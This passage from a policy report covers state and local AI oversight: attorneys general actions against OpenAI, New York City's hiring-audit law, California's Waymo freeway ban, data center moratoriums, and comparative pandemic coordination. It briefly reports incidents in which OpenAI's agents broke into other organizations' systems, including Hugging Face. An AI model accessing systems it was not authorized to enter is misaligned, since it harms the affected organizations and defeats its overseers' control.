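Congress can prevent disputes between enforcers by setting the order of enforcement in the statute. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires parents' consent before an online service collects personal data from children under 13. State attorneys general can enforce it, but they must sue in federal court, notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and wait if the FTC already has a case against the same company.

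### Attorneys general against OpenAI

States have mostly used general consumer-protection law against AI companies. Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own statutes. OpenAI has since drawn the most attention.

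| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Legal basis | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | State ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices; negligence, product liability and public nuisance | In state court, with no reported ruling on an injunction |
| June 12 | 42 attorneys general, through New York | Subpoena for company records | No joint suit |
| After a hack came to light in July | 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa | Letter with no legal force | At least five signers have sued since |
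| October 14 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | State consumer-protection statutes | Eight separate suits, with no reported rulings |

The *Complaint* by the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) has ten counts and names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. It accuses OpenAI of collecting young children's data in breach of COPPA, but it disclaims any federal claim and presents the breach as an unfair practice under Florida law. Florida therefore did not have to meet COPPA's conditions.

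Florida law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and the complaint says that tens of thousands of the state's ChatGPT users are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million, compared with $1 million for a single breach of California's frontier act. Florida prosecutors are also running a criminal investigation. The Florida Attorney General's Office said they opened it after reading ChatGPT conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025.

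OpenAI moved the civil case to federal court, arguing that the references to COPPA raised a federal question. Florida objected on July 10, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026). On September 10, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the federal judge had returned the case to state court. She rejected the argument of complete preemption, a rare doctrine under which a federal statute displaces state law so thoroughly that a state claim becomes a federal one. The dispute over which court should hear the case lasted most of the summer.

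On September 28 Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT and restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language. The state argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." It also cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had already announced that it would pause training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The injunction would make a version of that promise enforceable in court.

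A bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June, with New York's office issuing the subpoena for all of them, according to Today.Az's *OpenAI investigated by 42 US State attorneys general* (2026). They demanded information on advertising, user retention, health data, activities related to minors and seniors, and model sycophancy, meaning a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over records, so states can use it to get information about an AI developer that outsiders cannot see.

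The Hugging Face hack prompted a different group to write to the company. The Iowa Attorney General's Office says that 15 states told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it was able to run them responsibly. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general signed too, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* records. (The two offices disagree about whether Arkansas or Alaska was the fifteenth signer.)

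The October suits accuse OpenAI of hurting children and misleading adults about ChatGPT's safety. All but one of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The exception is Arizona's Kris Mayes, a Democrat. The June investigation, by contrast, had support from both parties. If the Republican attorneys general lost interest or settled with OpenAI, most of the current suits could end together.

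At least 33 of the 42 offices behind the subpoena have not sued. They may be relying on the others, or they may just as well still be reading documents. The states' investigation of Meta's social media platforms became public in November 2021, and most states sued in October 2023. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of nearly every state's claims, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). On the same timetable, an investigation that began in June 2026 would end in a settlement around March 2031.

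OpenAI's product will have changed many times by then. Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may predate August, when the company released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is safer. The investigations may have contributed to that release even without a judgment, but OpenAI also faced dozens of private lawsuits, and no one can separate the effects of the investigations from those of the lawsuits.

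Federal and state enforcers have taken opposite sides most openly in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined xAI's case against the state's AI act. Their relations vary by subject. Three months before the department backed xAI, 35 attorneys general had written to the company to demand stronger action against sexual images made with its Grok models. The two levels of government have not clashed as directly over children's use of chatbots. The FTC opened its own inquiry in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, and President Trump's order against state AI laws exempted child protection.

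Even so, state officials could not be sure of keeping their powers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that on the day of the June subpoena, the White House and Congress were discussing a deal to override some state AI laws in exchange for support on children's online safety. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, would not override generally applicable laws, so most of the claims against OpenAI would probably survive it.

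### Duplicate demands and conflicting orders

Companies object that they have to answer the same accusation repeatedly. OpenAI responded to the states by calling for policies that apply to the whole AI industry, "not just one company". It now has to defend itself against nine state suits under nine statutes, and the judges may rule differently on the same marketing claim. If it settled with Iowa, Nebraska could still ask for more.

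The states can reply that general consumer law already works this way. Companies that advertise nationally have long answered to both the FTC and the states. Attorneys general often reduce the duplication themselves. For example, the June subpoena replaced as many as 42 separate demands, and Meta settled with nearly every state at once.

Volkswagen's experience gives both sides some support. In 2016 the company agreed to a federal and Californian settlement worth up to $14.7 billion and paid another $603 million to 44 states over consumer claims. Some states and counties then sued again because Volkswagen had altered the cheating software in cars already on the road. Courts in Alabama and Tennessee held that federal law barred such claims, but the Ninth Circuit in 2020 and Ohio's supreme court in 2021 let them go ahead. The Ninth Circuit recognized that the company's liability could be staggering.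 Volkswagen could not have predicted which courts would allow the new suits, but in Ohio, at least, it settled in 2022 for $3.5 million, a small sum compared with what it had already paid.

The European Union limits duplicate punishment more strictly. Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million over the diesel emissions scandal in 2016, and German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not keep its fine if the two cases concerned the same facts, unless the authorities had coordinated them and the law had made the double penalty foreseeable. The rule protects companies, but it can also favor whichever authority finishes first. American law has no equivalent rule between states, although since 2018 the Justice Department has told its lawyers to take other enforcers' penalties into account.

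When several governments seek money from the same company, a judge or negotiator can take earlier payments into account. Orders about how a company builds its product are harder to reconcile. A court in one state might require OpenAI to verify the age of every ChatGPT user, while a court in another forbids it to collect the identity documents needed to do so. If the orders concerned only the finished service, OpenAI could comply with both by running a different version in each state.

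Florida has asked the circuit court in Highlands County, which has about 100,000 residents, to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. Such an order could determine what the company builds in San Francisco for users everywhere. There is much less precedent under general consumer law for an order of this kind than for one about advertising, and a court would have to consider whether it unduly burdened interstate commerce. If the order survived, it would bind OpenAI whatever the other eight states decided.

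## City and county rules under state power

The court in Highlands County can restrict OpenAI because it is a state court applying state law. The county's commissioners have far less power, and Florida grants all of it.

The US Constitution does not mention cities or counties. In *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania merge the city of Allegheny into Pittsburgh against the wishes of most Allegheny voters, reasoning that a state may reshape or abolish its municipalities as it likes. The *Printz* rule, which stops Congress from giving orders to state officials, does not protect a city from its own state.

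States give power to local governments in two main ways. Under Dillon's rule, a local government has only the powers the state has granted and those that necessarily follow from them, and courts resolve doubts against the local government. Under home rule, a city can govern its local affairs without asking the state's permission each time. Many states mix the two. Texas, for example, lets cities of more than 5,000 people adopt home-rule charters, but its counties may do only what state law authorizes.

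Home rule rarely stops a legislature that wants to override a city. In 2023 Texas barred local rules in whole fields of law, including finance, labor and natural resources, unless another state law allows them, and let businesses harmed by such rules sue the city or county. California and Illinois needed no special justification to bar their cities from regulating frontier AI.

### Mask orders that governors overrode

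On July 8, 2020, Atlanta's mayor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, ordered people to wear masks in public. A week later Governor Brian Kemp, whose own order only encouraged masks, suspended every stricter local mask rule in Georgia, and the next day he sued the city. He dropped the suit on August 13, before a judge ruled on it. On August 15 he allowed local mask rules in counties with more than 100 new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 residents over two weeks. Fines could not exceed $50, and a city could enforce its rule in a shop only if the owner agreed.

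Kemp had a strong legal case because Georgia's emergency law gives the governor broad powers. A lawyer relying on that law would probably have predicted that the state would win, and would have been wrong about what Atlanta could require by late August.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott repeatedly changed his position on mask rules. He barred local penalties for going without a mask in April 2020, required masks in most counties that July, dropped the requirement in March 2021, and then barred local governments from requiring masks. Trial judges in Dallas and San Antonio suspended this last ban, issued in July 2021, but the Texas Supreme Court blocked their orders within a week. On June 30, 2023, the court ruled in *Abbott v. Harris County* that the state's disaster law allowed the ban, 23 months after Abbott issued it and seven weeks after the federal public health emergency ended.

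Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, left local mask orders in place in September 2020 but suspended the fines for individuals who broke them. In 2021 he barred school districts from requiring masks unless parents could opt out. Several districts refused to comply, and the state withheld money equal to their board members' pay. The US Education Department then sent Alachua County's schools about $148,000 to make up the loss. A trial judge ruled against the state in August, but an appeals court let it resume enforcement two weeks later. In November the legislature ended the dispute by writing a ban into statute.

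Few studies have measured how such overrides affected health. Most compare places with and without an order. Kansas comes closest to a test of conflicting authority, because a law passed in June 2020 let its counties opt out of the governor's emergency orders. When Governor Laura Kelly required masks from July 3, 81 of the 105 counties opted out. The other 24 kept her order or issued their own.

*Trends in County-Level COVID-19 Incidence in Counties With and Without a Mask Mandate* (Van Dyke et al., 2020) found that by late August, daily cases per 100,000 people had fallen from 17 to 16 in the counties that kept mask orders and doubled from 6 to 12 in the others. The difference in trend is large, but the counties with orders started with a case rate nearly three times as high. Some of them may have been nearing a peak anyway, or their residents may already have been more careful.

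Two studies of Texas by the economist Dhaval Dave and colleagues reach different conclusions. *Were Urban Cowboys Enough to Control COVID-19?* (2020) covered the spring of 2020, when Dallas and other counties told residents to stay home before Governor Abbott's statewide order took effect on April 2. Phone location data showed that the share of people who stayed home all day rose by about 14% after a county's order. The early orders in urban counties accounted for roughly 90% of the slowdown in case growth across the state, so Abbott's order added little.

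*The Limits of Reopening Policy to Alter Economic Behavior* (2021) examined Abbott's March 2021 decision to lift Texas's mask rule and its limits on how many people businesses could admit. It compared Texas with a weighted mix of other states that had closely matched its earlier figures, and found no effect on cases or deaths over the next five weeks. Many Texans had probably settled their habits by then, and vaccination was under way. A governor's override therefore seems to matter most early in a crisis, when people are still looking to officials for instructions. Neither study can show what stricter rules in Austin or Houston would have achieved in 2021 if Abbott had allowed them.

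### New York City's hiring law

New York City's own consumer agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), enforces Local Law 144. The law requires employers to pay for a yearly independent audit of any automated hiring tool they use and to post a summary of the results on their websites.

The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. That just meets the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb that treats a lower ratio as evidence of discrimination. The city law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might then face a claim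 under federal law.

Employers largely control whether the law applies to them. DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. As a result, one employer may need an audit while another using the same software does not.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance about five months after enforcement began. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). They could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might have kept its audit private. The study's title refers to this situation, in which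 outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city keeps no public register, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The audits also left out applicants who hadn't stated their race or sex, which can change the result. In the example above, suppose 20 more women had applied without stating their sex and none had advanced. The women's true rate would be 40 out of 120, and their ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8.

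Federal discrimination law gives employers a reason not to publish their audits. The city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation that lasts a year costs at most $547,500. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring one. An employer that suspects its tool is biased may therefore find it safer to break the city's disclosure law than to publish evidence that a federal enforcer could use.

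The state audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 but did not override the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17. DCWP's reviewers had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

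DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This would be a considerable change, because Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the agency no power to investigate without a complaint.

Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden, became the agency's commissioner early in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given him more money, more staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The agency will have to divide its attention between those tools and personalized pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* says Levine's approach to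 AI is to enforce the city's existing laws, and Local Law 144 is the most obvious one.

An employer deciding in 2024 whether to pay for an audit could have counted how many were missing and correctly concluded that the city was unlikely to enforce the law. The law's text has not changed, but the employer could have learned much more about its risk in 2026 from the comptroller's audit and the November 2025 mayoral election than from the law. Job applicants are worse off, because they usually can't tell whether software ranked them, let alone whether the employer relied on the score enough for the law to apply.

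### Driverless cars in San Francisco

San Francisco has almost no legal power over driverless cars, even when one blocks a fire engine. California licenses the cars, and a federal agency regulates how safely companies build them.

| Body | Power over driverless cars | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Permits to test and deploy them | Suspended Cruise's permits in 2023; barred Waymo from freeways in 2026 |
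| California Public Utilities Commission | Permits to carry paying passengers | Let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at all hours in 2023 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Vehicle safety standards and recalls | Oversees recalls, such as Waymo's in June 2026 |
| San Francisco | None over licensing; runs the police and fire services | Logged incidents and objected to expansion |

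By early August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way. City officials asked the state utilities commission to delay the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's paid service. The commission approved the expansion on August 10 by three votes to one. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. In October a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the dragging.

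Cities then asked the legislature for their own power over driverless cars. A 2024 bill that would have let them license the cars failed, but another became law. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a formal notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV. The state still decides what to do about the violation.

California's DMV acted quickly in November 2026 after three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another seemed to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. It barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11 until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *Hazard to Public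 Safety*. Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that it was working with the state to resume service, as reported by Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

The ban was easier to foresee than most events in AI oversight. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to keep them out of highway construction zones. When the same thing happened again, a harsher restriction was the natural next step. But the DMV did not tell residents about the ban until November 17, six days after it took effect.

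Licensing lets a regulator act unusually fast. Florida has to persuade a judge before it can restrict ChatGPT, whereas California's DMV could restrict Waymo first and make the company prove that it deserved its permission back. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California has no authority in those cities, and their own states had not ordered the safety measure.

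### Data centers and the power to refuse a building

Cities and counties have the most influence over AI when it needs land. Data centers are hard to hide and, in most places, need local permits to open. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction. Most of these moratoriums give officials time to write standards for noise, water or power use. They also force companies to lobby hundreds of local councils as well as the governor.

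Local governments in California passed or proposed at least 26 data center moratoriums, bans or resolutions between June and late October, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026). In November, voters in about a dozen states decided local data center measures, including proposed bans in ten places in one state, according to Law360's *Where Data Center Bans Are On The Ballot*.

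Whether a local ban lasts depends on the state. In June 2026 San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers through its zoning code. State senator Paul Bettencourt promised to challenge the ban, according to Hallas (2026) in *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*. Unlike San Marcos, Texas counties have no general zoning power, and developers soon made legal threats against those in rural North Texas that tried to slow construction, according to Arauz Peña (2026) in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*. A developer's legal risk in Texas may therefore depend heavily on whether a site is inside city limits.

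States have also tried to stop data centers that towns want. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a bill, LD 307, that would have barred state and local agencies from accepting applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). The town of Jay had spent two years arranging a $550 million data center on the site of a paper mill that had provided about 22% of the town's tax base before closing in 2023. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24 because it made no exception for Jay.

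Mills said in the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* that she supported a moratorium and would have signed the bill with that exception. Kail reported in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban* that the Senate voted 20 to 11 to uphold the veto five days later and the House split 72 to 65, so neither chamber came near the two-thirds needed to override it. One town's project therefore kept the whole state open to data centers. On the day of the veto, Mills also signed a law that excludes data centers from Maine's business tax incentives.

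In New York, by contrast, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on July 14 that stops the state from issuing environmental permits for the largest data centers for up to a year, according to her office's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The order does not change local zoning, but a town that wants such a project must now wait for the state.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up their permits for large data centers and to offer federal land for them. The order cannot overrule a zoning board, and the White House's March 2026 proposal to Congress would leave zoning with the states. But developers may be able to avoid local zoning altogether by building on federal land.

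Residents can find out whether a data center is planned by reading the planning board's agenda and attending the hearing. Job applicants in New York City can't do as much to find out about a hiring tool. A town's finances may be as useful as its zoning code for predicting whether it will accept a data center. Jay, for example, wanted one because it had lost the mill's tax revenue.

### Seeing a harm and proving it

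Supporters of local AI rules argue that cities notice harm first. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), from the office of New York City Public Advocate Jumaane Williams, an elected watchdog, argues that New York should act early because states and cities have had to manage without a comprehensive national law. The stay-home orders in Texas and the San Francisco fire department's log suggest that local officials see some dangers sooner.

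The argument works best for harms that happen in a particular place, such as a blocked street or a strained water supply. Detecting discrimination by a hiring tool requires comparing thousands of applications, and the city has no better access to those records than the state or federal government. Often the employer doesn't have them either. Most employers rent the software from vendors based elsewhere, which the city cannot regulate, and Wright and colleagues note that auditors often can't access the vendor's system or training data.

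Opponents reply that cities lack the staff to enforce technical rules. New York's record seems to support them, but the state auditors found their 17 problems in documents the city had already read, and better procedures would have caught some of them without new engineers. More staff won't solve the harder problem, which is that inspectors can't tell from the outside whether an employer without an audit needed one. The city could solve that by requiring employers to declare which tools they use and why they consider them exempt.

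Few local governments have New York's money, and a town like Jay cannot employ its own power grid experts, but it can get expert help from the state. Maine's vetoed bill would have set up a council to help towns assess projects, according to AP's *Nation's First State Data Center Moratorium Vetoed by Maine Governor* (2026), and Mills said she would create a council by executive order to study the effects of data centers. California's traffic notices divide the work similarly, with police recording what they see and state engineers judging the cars. This arrangement only helps if the state acts on what the city reports. California's utilities commission had already heard about the fire department's 55 incidents when it approved the robotaxi expansion in August 2023.

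## How governments coordinate, or fail to: the pandemic evidence

Governments coordinate when they decide jointly or agree on what each will do. California's utilities commission did neither when it heard San Francisco's objections and then decided alone. The COVID-19 pandemic offers the best evidence on when governments coordinate, because many countries with several levels of government faced the same virus within weeks of each other, and political scientists recorded how each country responded.

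### Who decides, and whether they decide together

Debates about federations and the pandemic often focused on how much power the national government should have. Hegele and Schnabel (2021), in *Federalism and the management of the COVID-19 crisis*, separate that question from whether governments coordinate. Decisions can be centralized or decentralized, depending on whether the national government or the states make them, and either kind can be unilateral or coordinated, depending on whether a government acts alone or works the decision out with the others first. For example, a national government can limit itself to what the states have agreed to, and states that hold all the power can agree on a common rule.

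Hegele and Schnabel used official documents and press reports to classify decisions to impose and later ease restrictions in Austria, Germany and Switzerland during the first wave, in spring 2020. Austria and Switzerland centralized their decisions, while in Germany the states made most of them. Governments in Austria and Germany coordinated most decisions, but those in Switzerland mostly acted unilaterally.

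The law explains part of the difference. Switzerland's Epidemics Act moves most powers to the federal government during an "extraordinary situation", such as the one from March 16 to June 18, 2020. Germany's Infection Protection Act leaves most restrictions to the Länder and makes the federal government a coordinator.

A second study, *Explaining Intergovernmental Coordination during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Schnabel and Hegele, 2021), left out Austria, added Australia and Canada, and looked at the purchase of medical supplies as well as restrictions. Including supplies was useful because governments can coordinate on one subject and not on another. Canada's provinces, for example, set their own restrictions, but the federal government bought protective equipment in bulk for them.

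The widest comparison is Kleider and Toubeau (2026), in *What Determines the Responses of Multi-Level States to Crises?*, which covers thirteen countries over four periods of 2020. For each period they scored how much authority over health measures the regional governments had, and how much they shared with the national government. They count Australia as coordinating throughout the year, and Canada and the United States as not coordinating in any period. Adding those three to Hegele and Schnabel's classification gives this picture:

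| | Mostly coordinated | Mostly unilateral |
|---|---|---|
| National government made most decisions | Austria | Switzerland |
| States or provinces made most decisions | Germany, Australia | Canada, United States |

Each combination makes the rules hard to predict in a different way. In April 2020, a Swiss restaurant owner had to watch only one government, but it could change the rules without waiting for the cantons. A German chain had to follow sixteen sets of rules, though it could learn a lot about all of them from one meeting in Berlin.

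In these studies, coordination is a process that does not have to produce identical rules. Australia's leaders, for example, met frequently in 2020 while several states closed their borders to one another's residents.

### Germany and Italy

Germany is more decentralized than Italy, but it had less legal and political conflict over who was responsible during the first months of the pandemic. *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis* (Kuhn and Morlino, 2021) compared the two countries from March to August 2020, using laws, government decisions and politicians' statements in the national press. One might expect more conflict in a decentralized country, because more politicians have a claim to decide.

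They attribute this to Germany's institutions and political habits. German law was fairly clear that the Länder decided on lockdowns, and the heads of the federal and Länder governments were used to meeting informally and keeping to what they agreed. Italy's constitution makes health a shared responsibility. The national government can step in for the regions when public safety is severely threatened, but the regions can also issue their own orders. In the first weeks, regional orders overlapped with national ones and sometimes contradicted them.

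Shared power also let Italian politicians wait for each other, much as the two agencies did in Flint. According to Kuhn and Morlino, Attilio Fontana, the president of Lombardy, knew that the area around Bergamo urgently needed to close, but industrial lobbies were pressing the region's authorities to keep it open. He waited for the national decree of March 7–8 and later blamed the government in Rome for acting too late. Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte replied that Lombardy could have acted itself, as Veneto, Lazio and Campania had done.

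German premiers also worried about blame, but they dealt with it in advance by stressing that everyone had decided together, so that they would all share the blame for any failure. Kuhn and Morlino call this a pre-emptive blame game, and it may explain why the Länder were keenest on joint decisions when nobody knew which policy would work.

Comparing Italy and Germany cannot establish that institutions made the difference, because Italy's outbreak came first and Germany had extra weeks to watch it and prepare. But Germany's case is enough to refute the claim that decentralization always brings more conflict. Vampa (2021) reaches a similar view in *COVID-19 and Territorial Policy Dynamics in Western Europe*, which compares five countries. All five national governments tried to centralize, but Germany's did so by consent, while Spain's and Italy's met growing resistance from their regions.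 France had little open conflict because its regions had little power, yet it struggled to set up widespread testing, which decentralized Germany did sooner.

### What the leaders' councils could bind

Germany's state premiers have a standing council, the Ministerpräsidentenkonferenz (MPK). The chancellor normally joins them twice a year, but in 2020 she sometimes met them every week. Schnabel, Freiburghaus and Hegele (2022), in *Crisis management in federal states*, collected more than 900 resolutions and press releases that German and Swiss councils issued in 2019 and 2020. They coded how firmly each resolution committed the governments that adopted it. The share of MPK resolutions in which governments agreed on specific measures rose from 13.8% in 2019 to 58.1% in 2020.

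The commitment was political, since no court could enforce an MPK resolution and each Land had to turn it into its own order. The study counts governments' written promises, so it cannot show whether they kept them.

Switzerland's general council of cantonal governments became less active in 2020, issuing 8 resolutions and press releases, down from 16 the year before. Under a "gentlemen's agreement", it let the council of cantonal health directors deal with the federal government. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that the difference from Germany comes from how each country's cabinets work. A German premier can set policy for the whole cabinet, whereas a Swiss canton's ministers are equals, so no one minister can commit the others.

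To handle the emergency, Australia's prime minister set up the National Cabinet on March 13, 2020, with the heads of the state and territory governments, who all had an equal voice regardless of population, as *What Can Be Learned from the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Vaccination Rollout in Australia* describes. The National Cabinet had no legal power over its members.

These councils worked best in the first wave, after which their members coordinated less. In May 2020 the German leaders agreed on a threshold for local action of 50 new infections per 100,000 residents, but the Länder then adopted different policies. Thuringia and Brandenburg lifted all contact restrictions two weeks before the agreed date, while Bavaria added tests for returning vacationers. Elections were approaching in several Länder, and two premiers were competing to become the conservatives' candidate for chancellor.

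*Autonomy and accountability* (Barbaro, van Ewijk and Rode, 2025) traces the Länder's pandemic response into 2021. Data on school closures and stay-at-home rules show that the Länder acted almost together in the first wave but at increasingly different times in the second and third, although their leaders still met about every three weeks. The economists also analyzed 600 public statements by the premiers. A premier tended to stress the need for the Länder to decide for themselves when infections in their own Land were low compared with the others, and was more likely to call for national rules or point to the federal government when infections were high. The pattern held after the economists controlled for the premiers' ideology and their Länder's economic interests, so party loyalty alone does not explain it.

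The MPK's low point came in March 2021. On March 23, Chancellor Merkel and the premiers announced a near-total shutdown over Easter. Merkel withdrew the plan a day later, calling it her own mistake. In April the federal parliament passed a law that imposed closures and night curfews in any district with more than 100 new cases per 100,000 residents for three days in a row. Germany became more centralized because its governments no longer trusted one another to follow an agreement. Shopkeepers could also predict closures more easily under the new law than under the MPK, because the trigger was a published number.

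Australia's National Cabinet had similar trouble. In 2021 it agreed on a plan to reopen the country as the share of adults vaccinated passed 70% and then 80%. Western Australia had closed its border to other Australians in April 2020, and the High Court had upheld the closure. The state's premier promised to reopen on February 5, 2022, canceled that date about two weeks beforehand, and finally opened the border on March 3. The closure seems to have been popular with the state's residents, and the national plan could not force him to end it.

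Canada's federal government mostly convened and advised. Allin, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *The federal government and Canada's COVID-19 responses*, found that the country's relative success in the first wave did not last into the second in much of the country. Poor coordination hampered testing. Some provinces had growing backlogs of unprocessed tests while others regularly left laboratory capacity idle, and the country used an estimated 75% of its capacity on an average day.

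The four Atlantic provinces did better. They let their residents travel freely among them and required almost everyone else who entered to quarantine for 14 days. They had few cases and similar interests. Because each could shut its own border if a neighbor let the virus spread, they had less need for a binding agreement.

### Open conflict in Brazil and the United States

Brazil's governments fought over whether to impose any restrictions. President Jair Bolsonaro opposed lockdowns and in March 2020 tried to reserve key decisions on closures to the federal government. On April 15, the Supreme Court ruled that states and cities could impose their own restrictions. The next day, Bolsonaro fired his health minister, who had supported social distancing.

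In June the health ministry stopped publishing running totals of cases and deaths. News organizations started compiling the figures from state health departments, and the Supreme Court ordered the ministry to resume publishing them. Once the federal government had joined the dispute, even the data the states needed to coordinate were in doubt.

American governors had firm legal authority over closures, but in the first weeks they bid against one another, and against federal agencies, for ventilators and masks. Some also coordinated regionally. On March 16, 2020, New York, New Jersey and Connecticut closed their bars and restaurants on the same evening, partly to stop people from driving to the next state for a drink. In April, seven northeastern states agreed to plan their reopening together, and California, Oregon and Washington made a similar pact. The pacts produced shared principles,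 but each governor still chose when to reopen.

Lecours, Béland and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Intergovernmental Conflict in the COVID-19 Crisis*, compare the United States with Canada and Australia, where early conflict between governments was milder. They consider the form of government, the ties between national and state parties, and the strength of the arrangements for cooperation. They find, among other things, that the presidential system gave a populist outsider a route to power that a parliamentary system did not, because an Australian or Canadian prime minister has to rise through a party and keep its support in parliament.

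The European Union had fewer powers than Washington but, after a bad start, avoided this kind of fight. On February 28, 2020, Italy asked the other member states for help through the EU's disaster-relief program, and none responded. France, Germany and the Czech Republic restricted exports of protective equipment. By April, the share of Italians who said they would vote to leave the EU had risen sharply.

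Alexander-Shaw, Ganderson and Schelkle (2023), in *The strength of a weak centre*, argue that EU members cooperated because the union could fall apart and its institutions in Brussels were too weak to rescue anyone without the members' help. Nobody feared that the United States would break up, they argue, so its politicians could treat the pandemic as one more contest between parties. The argument is plausible but hard to test with only two cases. Another possible explanation is that the EU's national leaders, unlike most governors, had no president of a rival party to run against.

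### What one state's rules do to its neighbors

Acting alone does harm only if governments' choices affect each other. David Holtz and colleagues (2020) measured these effects in the United States in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*. They combined the dates of stay-at-home orders with movement data from more than 27 million phones. They used geography and the friendships of more than 220 million Facebook users to work out which states were closely connected.

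A state's own order reduced movement there, and so did orders elsewhere. When a third of the states most closely tied to a state issued orders, movement in that state fell about as much as if it had issued its own. Orders also affected movement in distant states, probably through friends, news and canceled trips.

Holtz and colleagues also built a model in which each state weighs only its own costs and benefits. They compared the result with the best joint policy and called the shortfall the "loss from anarchy". This loss grows with the number of states acting alone and the strength of effects across state lines.

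A simplified version shows the reason. Suppose restrictions of strength *x* cost a state *x*²/2 and bring its residents a benefit of *x*. If a third of its peers' orders are worth as much as its own, then all of them together would be worth three times as much, assuming the effect grows in a straight line. When every state chooses the same *x*, each gains

4*x* − *x*²/2

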